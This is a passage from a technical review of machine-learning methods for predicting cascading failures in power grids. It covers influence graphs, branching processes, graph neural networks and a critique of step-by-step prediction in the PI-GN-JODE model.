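A line that carries 50 MW before the failure and settles at 70 MW afterwards peaks at about 90 MW. If its limit is 80 MW, it passes the steady-state check but trips during the swing. The actual peak is usually slightly lower than this estimate, because damping shrinks the first swing.

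The test was whether the estimate could pick out the triggers that cause at least one further failure. Each method was scored by the area under a curve that plots recall against the rate of false alarms, where a perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The estimate scored close to 1 on every grid and setting, ahead of all the alternatives. The trigger line's load before the failure came second. Betweenness, which counts how many of the shortest paths through the network use a line, was on average only slightly better than guessing.

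The successful estimate uses only steady-state flows from before and after the failure. A solver can calculate the later flows from the snapshot and the trigger. Every simulation starts from a steady state and follows fixed equations, so the snapshot and trigger determine the outcome as fully as they do in a simple steady-state simulator. The study shows that a steady-state calculation can get the consequences of a snapshot wrong, but not that the snapshot lacks the information needed to predict them.

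The study is one of the reasons given for PI-GN-JODE's round-by-round prediction of cascades, but its results more directly support producing the training labels with a dynamic simulator. A model trained on steady-state labels would learn to predict that the five-node grid survives, however much data it had.

### Dynamic outcomes from static inputs

If a snapshot contains enough information to predict a dynamic outcome, a learned model should be able to find it. Titz, Kaiser and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Predicting Dynamic Stability from Static Features in Power Grid Models*, using the same kind of swing equation. They removed one line at a time and recorded whether the grid returned to a common frequency or permanently lost synchronism. They did this about 506,000 times across eight sets of synthetic grids with 50 or 120 nodes, some using the layout of the British grid and others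 imitating the American one.

The inputs were 27 features calculated from the grid just before the failure. The best model used gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Its average precision, which approximates the area under the precision-recall curve, had a mean above 0.996 across the eight sets.

Two kinds of feature contributed most. One is the highest line loading after the failure, as predicted by a linear calculation. The other is the redundant capacity ratio:

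r = flow on the failing line / spare capacity of all other paths between its ends

The three-line corridor shows why both measures are useful. The failing line carries 80 MW, and the other two have 30 and 50 MW to spare if thermal ratings replace the study's transfer limits. The ratio is exactly 1, so the other lines have just enough room in total. But power divides equally between them, and the linear calculation gives 120 MW on the 110-MW line, or 109% of its rating. The ratio measures how much power the grid could reroute at best, while the predicted loading accounts for how the power would divide between the lines.

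Features that describe only the wiring did poorly, as they did in Anwar's tests on PowerGraph, so a snapshot without power flows would be much less useful.

The models also worked on sets of grids they had not been trained on. The boosted trees lost some accuracy on these grids but still beat the best single measure, which combined the two features above. Titz and colleagues treat this test as a stand-in for moving from simulated to real grids, where failures are too rare to supply training data.

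These results fit well with those of Schäfer and colleagues. A steady-state check can miss a dynamic failure, but a model that works from steady-state inputs can still learn to predict one if its labels come from a dynamic simulation. However, the 2022 study did not simulate cascades. Only one line failed in each run, and lines never tripped from overload. The study suggests overload cascades as a possible extension. It also used heavily loaded grids so that enough failures would occur. Every run started from a steady state with no relay timers, faults or operators, so the study does not show how accurate such a model would be when h and u vary.

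### When and where to act

In the corridor example, a one-shot model could correctly predict a loss of 240 MW if nobody acts, whether the lines start warm or cool. But operators would have about 12.5 minutes to act if the lines start cool and 8.5 if they start warm. If arranging the cut takes ten minutes, they can save the corridor only when the lines start cool. Operators also can't tell from a single total for the whole grid which line to relieve.

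The deadline also affects the size of the cut. Before the 110-MW line trips, reducing the transfer by 20 MW is enough, because each line then carries 110 MW. After it trips, the last line can carry only 130 MW, so operators must cut 110 MW within about a minute.

Operators who act before the first failure need to know the predicted outcome, but not its timing. They can run the model at the present transfer of 240 MW, get a prediction of a large loss, and run it again at a lower transfer. The corridor's limit under the N-1 rule is 200 MW, at which it survives the loss of any one line. The decision claim is therefore a fair criticism of using one-shot models as guides during a cascade, but a much weaker criticism of using them to rank triggers in advance.

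Even during a cascade, part of the problem comes from the choice of label. A one-shot model can predict which lines will trip instead of a single total, which would help an operator decide where to act. On the 118-bus data, PI-GN-JODE did this in one shot with an F1 score of 0.975. Timing may also be predictable from static information. Schäfer and colleagues defined an "effective distance" between lines that is short where nodes are strongly coupled, so it can differ greatly from distance on a map. On the Spanish layout, it explained about 91% of the variation in when the cascade reached each line. In their model, the time of a failure depends largely on fixed properties of the grid. A one-shot model could learn such times if the labels included them, though on a real grid h would still limit its accuracy.

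A single snapshot does not show how fast the grid is changing. Mešter (2026), in *A Time-to-Boundary Margin for Transient Stability*, starts from the critical clearing time, the longest that a short circuit can last before generators lose synchronism. Control rooms compare it with the time their protection needs to disconnect the fault. In a simulation of a 39-bus grid, the critical clearing time was about 425 milliseconds and the protection needed 100 milliseconds, so the grid passed the check comfortably. The critical clearing time shrank as the loading rose, reaching 100 milliseconds at about 1.43 times the original loading. Beyond that point, the same fault would have made the generators lose synchronism.

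Mešter's margin is the time left before this happens:

M = (λ* − λ₀) / ρ

λ₀ is the present loading, λ* is the loading at which protection becomes too slow, and ρ is the rate at which the loading rises. With λ₀ at 1 and λ* at 1.43, an increase of 0.01 per second leaves 43 seconds, and an increase of 0.001 per second leaves more than seven minutes. The snapshot is the same in both cases. To estimate ρ, an operator needs at least two snapshots taken at different times, and the formula assumes that the rise continues at the same rate.

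In a simpler example with one generator, Mešter obtained warnings of 33, 16 and 6 seconds for slow, medium and fast changes. The range of speeds comes from the Iberian blackout, although that blackout began with overvoltage, which this version of the margin does not cover. Warnings this short would be useful mainly to automatic equipment.

*Limits of Predictability of Cascading Overload Failures in Spatially-Embedded Networks* goes further and calls real-time intervention impractical because cascades spread so quickly. If that were always true, the decision claim would have little practical importance, since operators could not use the timing. This fits the last seconds of all three blackouts described earlier, but not the first hour in Ohio in 2003. During that hour, operators could still have stopped the cascade by cutting demand, though the cut they needed grew as they waited. A prediction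 of only the blackout's final size would have stayed the same throughout that hour.

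## Learning which outages follow which

Unlike end-state labels, outage sequences record the order in which outages happened. With enough of these sequences, researchers can estimate how likely one component's outage is to follow another's. They store the estimates in an influence graph, a network whose nodes are usually lines and whose links carry these probabilities. The sequences can come from a simulator or a real grid.

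### Why the wiring diagram is a poor map

In a cascade, the next failure can be far from the last. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (Hines, Dobson and Rezaei, 2015) maps the blackout in the western United States on 2 July 1996, in which several successive failures were hundreds of kilometres apart. A simple model in which failures spread only from each line to the lines it touches cannot account for these distances.

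When a line fails, its power shifts to parallel paths that can be far away, as Path 44 was from the Arizona line in 2011. The next line to trip is often one with little spare capacity, and it can be anywhere on the grid.

Lines that fail together still tend to be wired to each other. Zhou, Dobson and colleagues (2019), in *A Markovian influence graph formed from utility line outage data*, found about 550 different sets of lines that had failed within the same minute on one North American grid. In about four-fifths of these sets, the lines had a bus in common.

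### Counting parents and children

Hines and colleagues divide each cascade into generations, starting with the trigger as generation 0. They treat the outages in one generation as the parents of those in the next. They divide the children equally among the parents, so if two outages are followed by three more, each of the two has 1.5 children.

For each line i, λᵢ is its average number of children. Of the children credited to line i, gᵢⱼ is the share that were line j. If the number of children follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, the probability that line j fails in the generation after line i is

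hᵢⱼ = 1 − exp(−λᵢgᵢⱼ)

A line with two children on average, a quarter of which are line j, therefore has a 39% chance of bringing down line j.

On a six-bus test grid, one line was a parent 106 times and had 401 child outages, an average of 3.78. The other eight lines each averaged less than one. No other outage ever caused that line to fail, so making it less likely to trip during a cascade would achieve nothing, though preventing its initial failure would help a great deal.

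Sharing the credit causes errors when two outages cause another only in combination. At a transfer of 200 MW, the three-line corridor from earlier sections survives the loss of any one line but not of two. Suppose the data contain ten cases where line A fails alone, ten where line B fails alone, and ten where both fail and bring down line C. A and B then have an average of 0.25 children each. In the graph, C has a 22% chance of failing after A alone, although the true chance is zero. After A and B fail together, it has a 39% chance, although it is certain to fail. Hines and colleagues acknowledge that outages interact, but note that models that assume they act independently have still predicted the total number of outages well.

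### When each outage causes nearly one more

Without the identities of the lines, the model becomes a branching process, in which each outage independently causes a random number of others. If that number averages λ, one initial outage leads on average to this many outages in all:

1 + λ + λ² + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

The total is 2 when λ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99, so a small increase in stress raises the total far more when λ is already close to one. Above one, the formula no longer applies, and a cascade has some chance of continuing until few lines are left to trip.

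Cascade sizes vary widely around the average. At λ = 0.92, about 40% of initial outages cause no others, and about 5% lead to cascades of 50 or more outages. Reducing λ to 0.79 makes cascades of that size 85% less common.

Those two values come from a test on the Polish grid, in a winter-peak state that satisfied the N-1 rule. Hines and colleagues simulated all 4.2 million pairs of branch outages with the linear simulator DCSIMSEP, and only 3,170 pairs caused any further outage. After the first generation, each outage caused an average of 0.92 further outages. The researchers used the influence graph to choose ten lines, doubled their flow limits and simulated every pair again. The average fell to 0.79, and cascades of 50 or more outages became 94% less frequent.

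They also tried upgrading ten lines chosen using a conventional index of how much a line's outage loads the rest of the grid. The table compares average results over 614 pairs that caused long cascades.

| | No upgrade | Ten lines from the conventional index | Ten lines from the influence graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand not served | 5,910 MW | 3,682 MW | 1,324 MW |
| Further outages | 55.8 | 42.5 | 14.1 |

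This is good evidence for the choice of lines, because the simulator measured the improvement independently of the graph. But the graph came from the same pairs in the same grid state, so the test does not show whether those ten lines would also be the right choice in summer.

### Cutting utility records into generations

A utility's outage log gives times but does not mark where cascades or generations begin. Zhou and colleagues used a public log from the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the transmission grid in the northwestern United States. The log gives the time of each automatic line outage to the nearest minute. They counted an outage as the start of a new cascade if it came an hour or more after the previous one. Within a cascade, they grouped outages less than a minute apart into one generation.

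Suppose two lines fail at 14:02 and others fail at 14:20, 14:55 and 16:10. The first four outages form a cascade of three generations. The last follows a gap of 75 minutes, so it starts a new cascade.

This method keeps the order of the generations but discards the time between them. The 26 minutes between the first two line failures in the 2003 blackout would count the same as a gap of two minutes. The one-hour rule also groups some unrelated outages together. Zhou and colleagues estimated these at about 6% and adjusted their probabilities to account for them.

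The log covers 14 years starting in 1999 and contains 9,741 outages on 614 lines. The rules grouped them into 6,687 cascades, 87% of which ended after the first generation.

To avoid sharing credit between parents, the researchers treated each set of lines that failed together as a separate state. Their model is a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. They illustrate the counting with four invented cascades:

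| Cascade | Generation 0 | Generation 1 | Generation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Line 1 | Line 3 | Line 2 |
| 2 | Line 2 | Lines 1 and 3 | |
| 3 | Line 3 | Line 1 | |
| 4 | Line 1 | | |

Line 1 fails alone three times. Line 3 fails next in one of those cases, and the cascade stops in the other two, so the probability that line 3 follows is one third and the probability that the cascade stops is two thirds. The method treats "lines 1 and 3" as a separate state. Applied to the corridor, it would correctly show that A alone never brings down C and that A and B together always do.

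In principle, 614 lines can form 2⁶¹⁴ sets, but only 1,093 appeared in the log. Many were rare, so Zhou and colleagues moved the estimated probabilities for these sets towards the average. For a set that started n cascades, c of which stopped there, they estimated the probability of stopping as (c + 2.18) / (n + 2.5). If a set appeared once and another outage followed, the raw estimate is zero, but the adjusted one is 62%.

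The longer a cascade had lasted, the more likely it was to continue, at least at first. Only 13% of cascades went beyond the first generation. Of those, 31% went beyond the second, and the share that continued rose to 44%, 61% and 73% over the next three. It then stayed between 70% and 78% for several generations.

About 0.22% of cascades had ten or more generations, or only about 15 cascades in 14 years. The model's distribution of cascade lengths fits the log almost perfectly, but this is weak support for the model because the researchers had adjusted it to reproduce the share of cascades that continued from each generation. The fit does not test whether the model correctly predicts which lines fail.

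The model's main practical result is a list of the ten lines that appear most often in the later parts of long cascades. If upgrades made these lines 80% less likely to fail after other outages, cascades of ten or more generations would become 45% rarer in the model. Upgrading ten random lines would make them only 11% rarer on average. None of the ten critical lines was among the ten that most often started cascades. Making the lines in that second group 80% less likely to fail first would reduce the number of cascades of all sizes by 19%. Unlike the Polish results, these figures come entirely from the influence model and were not checked with a power flow simulation.

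A log this long also mixes very different operating conditions. Suppose the three-line corridor carries 240 MW on half of the recorded days and 180 MW on the rest. Losing the 100-MW line always brings down the 110-MW line on the first kind of day and never on the second. An influence graph built from all the days gives a probability of 50%, which is wrong for both kinds of day. Zhou and colleagues suggest building separate graphs for high and low loading or for good and bad weather, but each graph would be built from fewer than 15 large cascades.

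The log also cannot be used to estimate the probability of an outage sequence that has never happened. The correction for unrelated outages gives every unrecorded transition out of a state the same tiny probability, however plausible the transition is. A set of lines that has never failed together has no state in the model.

### Using every earlier outage

Looking back only one generation is another limitation. In *GRNN-based Real-time Fault Chain Prediction*, Dwivedi and Tajer (2023) argue that this can be reasonable early in a cascade but is inadequate later, when the next failure depends on more of the cascade's history. They also object that influence graphs keep the links between components fixed as the cascade develops. They propose a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier steps.

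A simpler option is to use the present status of every line, which includes all earlier failures but not their order. Wu, Wu and Modiano, in *Predicting Failure Cascades in Large Scale Power Systems*, calculate a score for each line i at the next step:

sᵢ(next) = Σⱼ dᵢⱼ × (probability that i stays in service, given the present status of j)

The weights dᵢⱼ measure how much each line j influences line i, and they add up to 1 for each line i. Suppose line C depends on line A with weight 0.7 and on line B with weight 0.3. C has a 98% chance of staying in service given that A is working, the same chance given that B is working, and a 40% chance given that A has failed. If A fails and B does not, C's score is the weighted average of the chances for A and B, 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.98, or about 0.57. The model predicts that C will fail if this score is below C's threshold, which it takes from the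 most similar trigger in the training data. It then repeats the calculation with the new line statuses.

Wu and colleagues trained the model on up to 50,000 simulated cascades per grid, each starting with two line failures. The table gives the average errors on two of their grids. The third column includes only lines that failed in at least one training cascade.

| Grid and power flow | Error in number of failures | Lines with wrong final status | Error in time of failure |
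|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354-bus, linear | 3.9% | 9.6% | 0.91 steps |
| 1,354-bus, alternating-current | 3.2% | 7.7% | 0.32 steps |
| 2,383-bus, linear | 3.1% | 7.4% | 0.81 steps |
| 2,383-bus, alternating-current | 2.1% | 6.0% | 1.2 steps |

Each step is one of the simulator's rounds, not a unit of time. The model was between 60 and about 870 times faster than the simulator. In the most favourable case, the model took 34 seconds for 1,000 cascades, while the simulator took more than eight hours.

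These scores mostly measure how well the model predicts very large cascades. The 2,383-bus grid is the Polish one, but without the adjustments Hines and colleagues made to satisfy the N-1 rule. With linear power flow, the cascades averaged 598 line failures, and the smallest had 110. A model trained on such data cannot learn which pairs of outages are harmless. The model did worst on lines that rarely fail, often predicting that they would stay in service. For these lines, more training data could increase the share of failures it missed.

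The weights also help identify dangerous triggers. Wu and colleagues chose the ten lines with the most total influence and simulated every pair of them. In five of six settings, between 55% and 68% of these pairs caused cascades as large as those in the top quarter of the training data, but in the sixth, none did.

Other researchers have extended the idea. *Advisory Tool for Managing Failure Cascades in Systems with Wind Power* (2022) adds a second set of weights to predict how much demand is cut. In *A Dual Power Grid Cascading Failure Model for the Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhou, Li and Lu (2024) train an attention network, a type of model also used to process language, to learn the links between lines.

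### Pairs and grids absent from the data

A model can estimate how strongly one line's outage influences another, even if the two have never failed in sequence, if it learns from the lines' properties instead of their names. Graph neural networks do this by applying the same weights everywhere in the grid. *Prediction and mitigation of nonlocal cascading failures using graph neural networks* (Jhun, Choi and colleagues, 2022) trained one on 10,000 small synthetic grids and then used it on larger and real ones.

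The researchers used the network to rank nodes by "avalanche centrality", which is high for nodes that often fail because of others and bring down many others when they fail. They then reinforced nodes in that order and measured how much the average cascade shrank. Their score is 0 if the cascades disappear immediately and 1 if reinforcement has no effect until every node is reinforced.

| Grid | Random order | Ranking from full simulation | Ranking from the neural network |
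|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 8,000 nodes | 0.446 | 0.101 | 0.111 |
| Spain | 0.489 | 0.232 | 0.235 |
| France | 0.486 | 0.218 | 0.231 |
| UK | 0.462 | 0.279 | 0.423 |

The neural network's ranking was nearly as good as the simulated one except on the UK grid, where it was little better than a random order. On larger synthetic grids, its predictions of the centrality values quickly became inaccurate, but its rankings remained useful.

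But these cascades do not follow the physics of a power grid. A node's load is its betweenness, a measure that did little better than guessing in the simulations by Schäfer and colleagues. A node fails when its load exceeds its original value by more than a set margin. The results show that a neural network can learn cascades that jump across a grid, but they are little help in deciding which substations to reinforce.

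One of the simulations also shows that reinforcement can make a cascade larger. On the French grid, protecting one node increased the number of failures from 5 to 33, because traffic kept flowing through that node and overloaded others along the route. Zhou and colleagues represented upgrades only by lowering the probability that a line fails, which does not capture this effect.

Xiang, Cautis and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Cascading Failures with a Hyperparametric Diffusion Model*, use physical properties as well as the wiring. They calculate the probability that line u brings down line v as

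pᵤᵥ = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ·xᵤᵥ))

where xᵤᵥ is a list of features of the two lines, such as impedance and capacity, and θ is a list of learned weights. All pairs share the same θ, so each recorded outage helps to estimate the probabilities for every pair, including pairs that never appear in the data.

They tested the model on the IEEE 300-bus grid, with 100,000 simulated runs for each version of the grid. They scored it by the relative error in how often it predicted each line would fail, averaged over the most critical 5% of lines. This score does not measure whether the model correctly predicts which lines fail in a particular cascade.

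When the researchers removed one line from the grid without retraining the model, the error averaged about 0.3, with occasional peaks between 0.6 and 0.8. They consider the earlier influence models unusable after such a change without new training data.

Changes in demand were harder to handle. The researchers multiplied demand in one part of the grid by up to ten. When the new model was trained at a factor of 4, its error was about 0.6 once the factor exceeded 4.2, similar to that of the method of Hines and colleagues. Retraining at each level reduced the new model's error to between 0.2 and 0.3. At factors from 9 to 10, near the grid's limit, the new model was clearly better than the older method even without retraining, but its error still rose to about 0.6.

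The model calculates its features from the power flow before the first outage. The probability that one line brings down another therefore stays the same throughout a cascade, even though each trip changes the flows on the remaining lines.

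## Predicting a cascade step by step

Step-by-step prediction takes account of the changes that each trip makes to the grid. The model predicts the next failures, removes the failed branches from its description of the grid, and predicts again from the result. The procedure resembles a simulator's loop, with a learned function in place of the power flow calculation:

1. Start from the snapshot and remove the trigger.
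2. Estimate the probability that each remaining branch fails in the next round.
3. Treat every branch above a threshold, such as 0.5, as failed.
4. Update the description of the grid.
5. If any branch failed, go back to step 2. If none did, or the model has reached its limit on rounds, stop.

In symbols,

ŝ(r + 1) = g(ŝ(r))

where ŝ(r) is the predicted state after round r and g is the learned function. Researchers call such a model autoregressive, because each output becomes part of the next input. The result is an order of failures as well as an end state. An operator can also intervene between rounds, by replacing a predicted state with a measured one or by testing a remedy. The drawback is that from the second round on, the model works from its own predictions, including the wrong ones.

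### How errors build up

The three-line corridor shows how a small mistake can grow. Suppose it carries 210 MW when the 100-MW line fails. The other two lines, rated at 110 and 130 MW, then carry 105 MW each, and the cascade stops. If a model wrongly predicts that the 110-MW line trips, the last line has to carry all 210 MW in the next round. A trip is the correct prediction for that load, so an error over a 5-MW margin leads to a false forecast that the city loses its whole supply.

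A missed failure has the opposite effect. At 240 MW, a model that misses the trip of the 110-MW line stops after one round and predicts no loss. Other errors don't affect the predicted final loss. If the model predicts at 240 MW that both remaining lines trip in round 1, it still predicts the correct loss despite getting the order wrong.

Even a very accurate model will make some errors on a larger grid. Suppose a model predicts each of the 118-bus grid's 186 branches correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors. It would then get a whole round right 83% of the time, and five rounds in a row 39% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and some are harmless, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the chance of a perfect sequence falls.

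### Two models that avoid the feedback

The recurrent fault-chain model that Dwivedi and Tajer proposed in 2023 avoids this problem by running a power flow calculation after every step. A fault chain is a sequence of outages. The program picks a component to remove, a linear power flow calculation gives the new state of the grid, and the program picks again. Training rewards it for the demand lost at each stage, including later ones, so it can learn to choose an outage that does little damage at first but prepares a large loss. Its memory is a list of numbers for each bus:

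Z(i) = σ( H₁(X(i)) + H₂(Z(i − 1)) )

X(i) is the state of the grid at stage i, and Z(i) summarizes all the stages so far. H₁ and H₂ are learned operations that combine each bus's data with that of its neighbours.

On a 39-bus grid, the best version found chains totaling about 110,000 MW of lost demand, compared with 61,000 MW for the best earlier method in the same test. About 17% of its chains passed the threshold for a serious loss, compared with 9% for the earlier method. But the model searches for the most damaging sequence an outage could start, which may not be the most likely one. It also still needs a solver at every stage.

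In *Power Failure Cascade Prediction using Graph Neural Networks*, Chadaga, Wu and Modiano present a model that predicts the step at which each branch fails, without calculating flows between steps or feeding its predictions back as input. These step numbers describe the whole cascade because a failed branch stays out of service in their simulations. For each branch, the model estimates a probability for every possible step and picks the most likely one, handling all branches in a single pass. The labels therefore keep the order of failures, which Varbella and colleagues leave out of PowerGraph's masks.

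The graph network's inputs are the net power at each bus, the wiring and the trigger. Chadaga and colleagues trained one network for an 89-bus grid and one for the 118-bus grid, using 200,000 simulated cascades for each. Every cascade began with two random outages, with demand set randomly between one and two times the standard level. They compared each network with several influence models of the kind Wu and colleagues developed, each trained for one demand level. The graph network predicted the number of failures with less error at every demand level tested, and got the final status of about half as many branches wrong. However, the influence models did better on some branches that fail in about half of all cascades.

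| Time for 1,000 cascades | 89-bus grid | 118-bus grid |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 24.2 s | 62.5 s |
| Influence model | 2.35 s | 1.86 s |
| Graph network | 0.53 s | 0.28 s |

The two learned models ran on a graphics card and the simulator on an ordinary processor, which accounts for some of the difference in speed. The graph network is faster than the influence model partly because it can process many cascades at once. This is harder with an influence model because the number of steps varies from cascade to cascade.

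Chadaga and colleagues believe their model predicts the failure steps better because it avoids accumulated errors. That is plausible, but the two models differ in much more than the feedback, so the comparison does not isolate its effect. Their model also predicts all the failure steps in one pass, each branch separately, so it could predict that the 130-MW line in the corridor fails at step 2 while the 110-MW line never fails, a sequence the simulator could not produce.

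### Training on the model's own outputs

A model that does feed its predictions back can at least practise doing so. In the simplest form of training, called teacher forcing, the model receives the true state at the start of every round. It never has to continue from a wrong state in training, but it often will in use. Scheduled sampling gradually replaces the true states with the model's own. *Physics-Informed Graph Neural Jump ODEs for Cascading Failure Prediction in Power Grids*, in which Sevak, Jadhav and Bui present the model PI-GN-JODE, sets the probability of using the true failures as

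τ = max(0, 1 − t / T)

where t is the number of passes through the training data so far and T is the length of the schedule. With T at 60, as on the 24-bus grid, the model receives the true failures in three quarters of its updates after 15 passes, in half after 30, and in none after 60.

This method can train the model on wrong labels. Suppose that, in the corridor example, the model wrongly predicts during training that the 110-MW line trips at a transfer of 210 MW, and continues from that state. The label for the next round still comes from the original simulation, in which nothing tripped, so training pushes the model to predict that a line rated at 130 MW survives a flow of 210 MW. A correct label would require rerunning the simulator from the model's mistaken state, and doing this throughout training would take a lot of computing time.

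The model performed best after 42 training passes on the 24-bus grid and 72 on the 118-bus grid. According to the formula, it was then still receiving the true failures in 30% and 40% of updates, respectively. Performance fell once that share dropped below 20%, and Sevak and colleagues suggest never letting it reach zero, although the model never receives the true failures in actual use. They did not train a version without scheduled sampling for comparison, so it is unknown how much the method helps.

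They also multiply the penalty for errors by 0.95 for each further round, which keeps the least reliable predictions from dominating the training. The drawback is that training does slightly less to correct errors at the end of the cascade.

### How PI-GN-JODE works

PI-GN-JODE has four parts, which correspond loosely to the physics of a cascade. They run once in the one-shot form and once per round in the multi-round form.

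The encoder is a graph neural network. It starts with 11 numbers for each bus, such as voltage, demand and generation, and 12 for each branch, such as flow, rating and loading. Each bus then combines the messages from its neighbours, with weights that depend on this score:

score(j → i) = qᵢ · (kⱼ + W eⱼᵢ)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are learned descriptions of the two buses, eⱼᵢ describes the branch between them and W is a table of weights. Because the score depends on the branch, the model can give more weight to a message that reaches a bus over a heavily loaded line. The encoder repeats this step three times on the 24-bus grid and four times on the 118-bus grid.

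The neural differential equation represents the shift of power between trips. It treats the descriptions of all the buses, H, as quantities that change continuously:

dH/dt = f(H)

where f is another learned layer of message passing. To find H at a later time, a solver would normally take many small steps. PI-GN-JODE takes one, using Euler's method, which assumes that the initial rate of change holds for the whole interval. With the interval set to 1, the result is

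H(1) = H(0) + f(H(0))

A single Euler step can be far off for a real physical process. A line with a thermal time constant of ten minutes completes 63% of its temperature rise in ten minutes, but one Euler step of that length gives 100%. A learned f can compensate for such errors, but the step is still one more layer of message passing with its output added to its input. The model computes no states in between, and the paper describes the interval as abstract rather than physical time. An operator therefore cannot use the model to judge whether a trip is ten seconds or ten minutes away.

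The jump handler represents the trips themselves. It estimates a trip probability for each branch from the descriptions of the branch and its two end buses. For each branch above 0.5, it calculates a change to the descriptions of both buses. In simplified form, the update at a bus is

h(new) = h + γ w Δh

Δh is the sum of the changes from the tripped branches at that bus, w is the highest trip probability among its branches, and γ is a learned scale that starts at 0.1. A bus with no tripped branches keeps its description. Separate output layers then predict which branches and buses fail, whether more than 5% of demand is lost, and the share of demand not served.

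The last part is a penalty during training for violating the balance of power. From the bus descriptions, the model estimates the power supplied at each bus and the flow on each branch. The penalty is the average over all buses of

(supply + flow in − flow out)²

If the model estimates a supply of 50 MW at a bus with 30 MW flowing in and 70 MW flowing out, the imbalance is 10 MW and the penalty grows. The penalty encourages the estimates to be consistent with each other, but nothing in the training objective ties them to the true supply and flows. A model that estimated zero everywhere would have no penalty.

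Sevak and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to measure their effect. The table shows results for the one-shot form on the 118-bus grid. The branch score is the area under the precision-recall curve for predicting which branches fail, and R-squared is for predictions of the share of demand not served.

| Model | Branch score | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Full PI-GN-JODE | 0.991 | 0.951 |
| Without the power-balance penalty | 0.960 | 0.858 |
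| Without the jump handler | 0.945 | 0.844 |
| Without the differential equation | 0.929 | 0.848 |
| Encoder only | 0.949 | 0.855 |
| Graph convolutional network | 0.948 | 0.912 |
| Network without message passing | 0.946 | 0.855 |

The full model is clearly the best, and removing any one part lowers R-squared to about the level of the encoder alone. Sevak and colleagues take this as evidence that the parts work together. But the drop is also puzzling, because the plain graph convolutional network has none of these parts and still has a higher R-squared than every reduced version. On PowerGraph's 24-bus data, the encoder alone had nearly the same balanced accuracy as the full model (99.5% versus 99.6%) and a slightly smaller error in demand not served. The physical interpretation of each part is therefore less certain than the overall result.

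### Two failure rates for one grid

The paper reports a branch failure rate on the 118-bus grid of about 0.08% in its description of the data, but 1.4% in its discussion of the scores. It does not explain the difference, but the trigger outages would account for it. The simulations start with an average of 2.45 of the 186 branches lost, or 1.32%, and adding the 0.08% gives 1.4%.

If the labels behind the branch scores do include the triggers, about 94% of the failures to predict are triggers, which are already marked in the input. A model that copied these marks and ranked all other branches at random would score about 0.946. The network without message passing scored exactly 0.946, and most of the other models in the table scored close to that. The full model's score of 0.991 would still show that it finds most of the later trips, but those would be only about 6% of the failures counted.

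The 24-bus results support this explanation. The failure rate there is about 2.5%, so it can't include the triggers, which alone would make up 3.6%. On that grid, the network without message passing scored 0.494 and PI-GN-JODE scored 0.868. The difference in labels could also explain why the model appears to do better on the larger grid. Sevak and colleagues attribute that improvement to the grid's richer structure.

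### One shot against several rounds

PI-GN-JODE allows a fairly direct comparison of one-shot and step-by-step prediction because its two forms use the same architecture and test cases. In the multi-round form, the model marks the branches and buses it has predicted to fail, updates its description of each bus, and runs the four parts again. It predicts the demand not served only after the last round.

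| Grid | Form | Branch score | Bus score | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-bus | One-shot | 0.868 | 0.832 | 0.708 |
| 24-bus | Multi-round | 0.842 | 0.750 | 0.648 |
| 118-bus | One-shot | 0.991 | 0.973 | 0.951 |
| 118-bus | Multi-round | 0.887 | 0.796 | 0.728 |

The one-shot form performs better on every measure in the table. On the 118-bus grid, it leaves about 5% of the variation in lost demand unexplained, compared with 27% for step-by-step prediction. In the whole comparison, predicting step by step improved only the F1 score for buses on the 24-bus grid, from 0.776 to 0.787.

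These results do not settle whether temporal models are worthwhile, because the 118-bus cascades have so little sequence to learn. Only 16% of the simulated cases had a cascade, and none lasted more than two rounds. Sevak and colleagues explain that this grid has many parallel paths, so it either absorbs an outage or fails in a single wave. The input may also show which branches will trip first. The paper calls the input flows "pre-contingency" but also places them after the initial outage, when those branches would already appear overloaded.

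The task also gives the multi-round form no advantage. The simulator follows fixed rules from a known start, so the first snapshot, which both forms receive, already determines the outcome. The multi-round form never receives measurements from later in the cascade, so it has to predict the intermediate rounds itself. The comparison measures how much this worsens its predictions, but doesn't test whether real observations of those rounds would help. Because time in the differential equation is abstract, the model could not use the seconds between trips even if the data contained them.

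Error accumulated over rounds probably doesn't explain the whole gap either, because the multi-round form loses less on the 24-bus grid, where cascades last up to five rounds and such errors should matter more. Sevak and colleagues suggest that errors also add up across the larger grid's many branches, and that its high one-shot scores leave more room to fall. Another possible reason is that the update between rounds marks the failed branches but does not recompute the flows, so the model has to infer the new loading. If the multi-round branch score of 0.887 uses labels that include the triggers, it is lower than a model could get by copying its input, which would suggest a problem with the training more than a limit of step-by-step prediction.

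### Observing the first steps

Biswas and Naeini, in *Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction*, give their models the true state of the grid after each of the first few failures, information that PI-GN-JODE lacks. The models use these observed steps to predict the final size of the cascade rather than the next failure. They sort cascades into four classes by the share of lines lost: up to 10%, 10 to 30%, 30 to 60%, and more than 60%.

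In their simulations, exactly one line fails at each step after the two initial failures. The input is the flow on every line after each observed step. On the 118-bus grid, the accuracy of the best model rose with the number of steps it received:

| Steps observed | Lines already failed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 11 | About 0.97 |

Always guessing the most common class would give an accuracy of 0.44, so even two steps are informative. Most of the improvement comes early, and steps five to ten add only about three percentage points.

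This is direct evidence that observing a cascade helps a model predict its size. The simulator again follows fixed rules, so the initial state and the two failed lines determine the outcome. The result therefore does not show that the first snapshot lacked the necessary information. Each observed step gives the model part of the calculation it would otherwise have to learn. On a real grid, later measurements could also reveal hidden conditions such as a faulty relay, but these simulations have none.

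Some of the later improvement may also come from cascades that are nearly over. By the tenth step, 11 lines have failed, or 6% of the grid, so a cascade that has stopped by then must be in the smallest class. That class makes up about 12% of the data. Its F1 score rose from 0.86 to 0.91 when the best model received eight steps instead of four, the largest improvement of any class on this grid.

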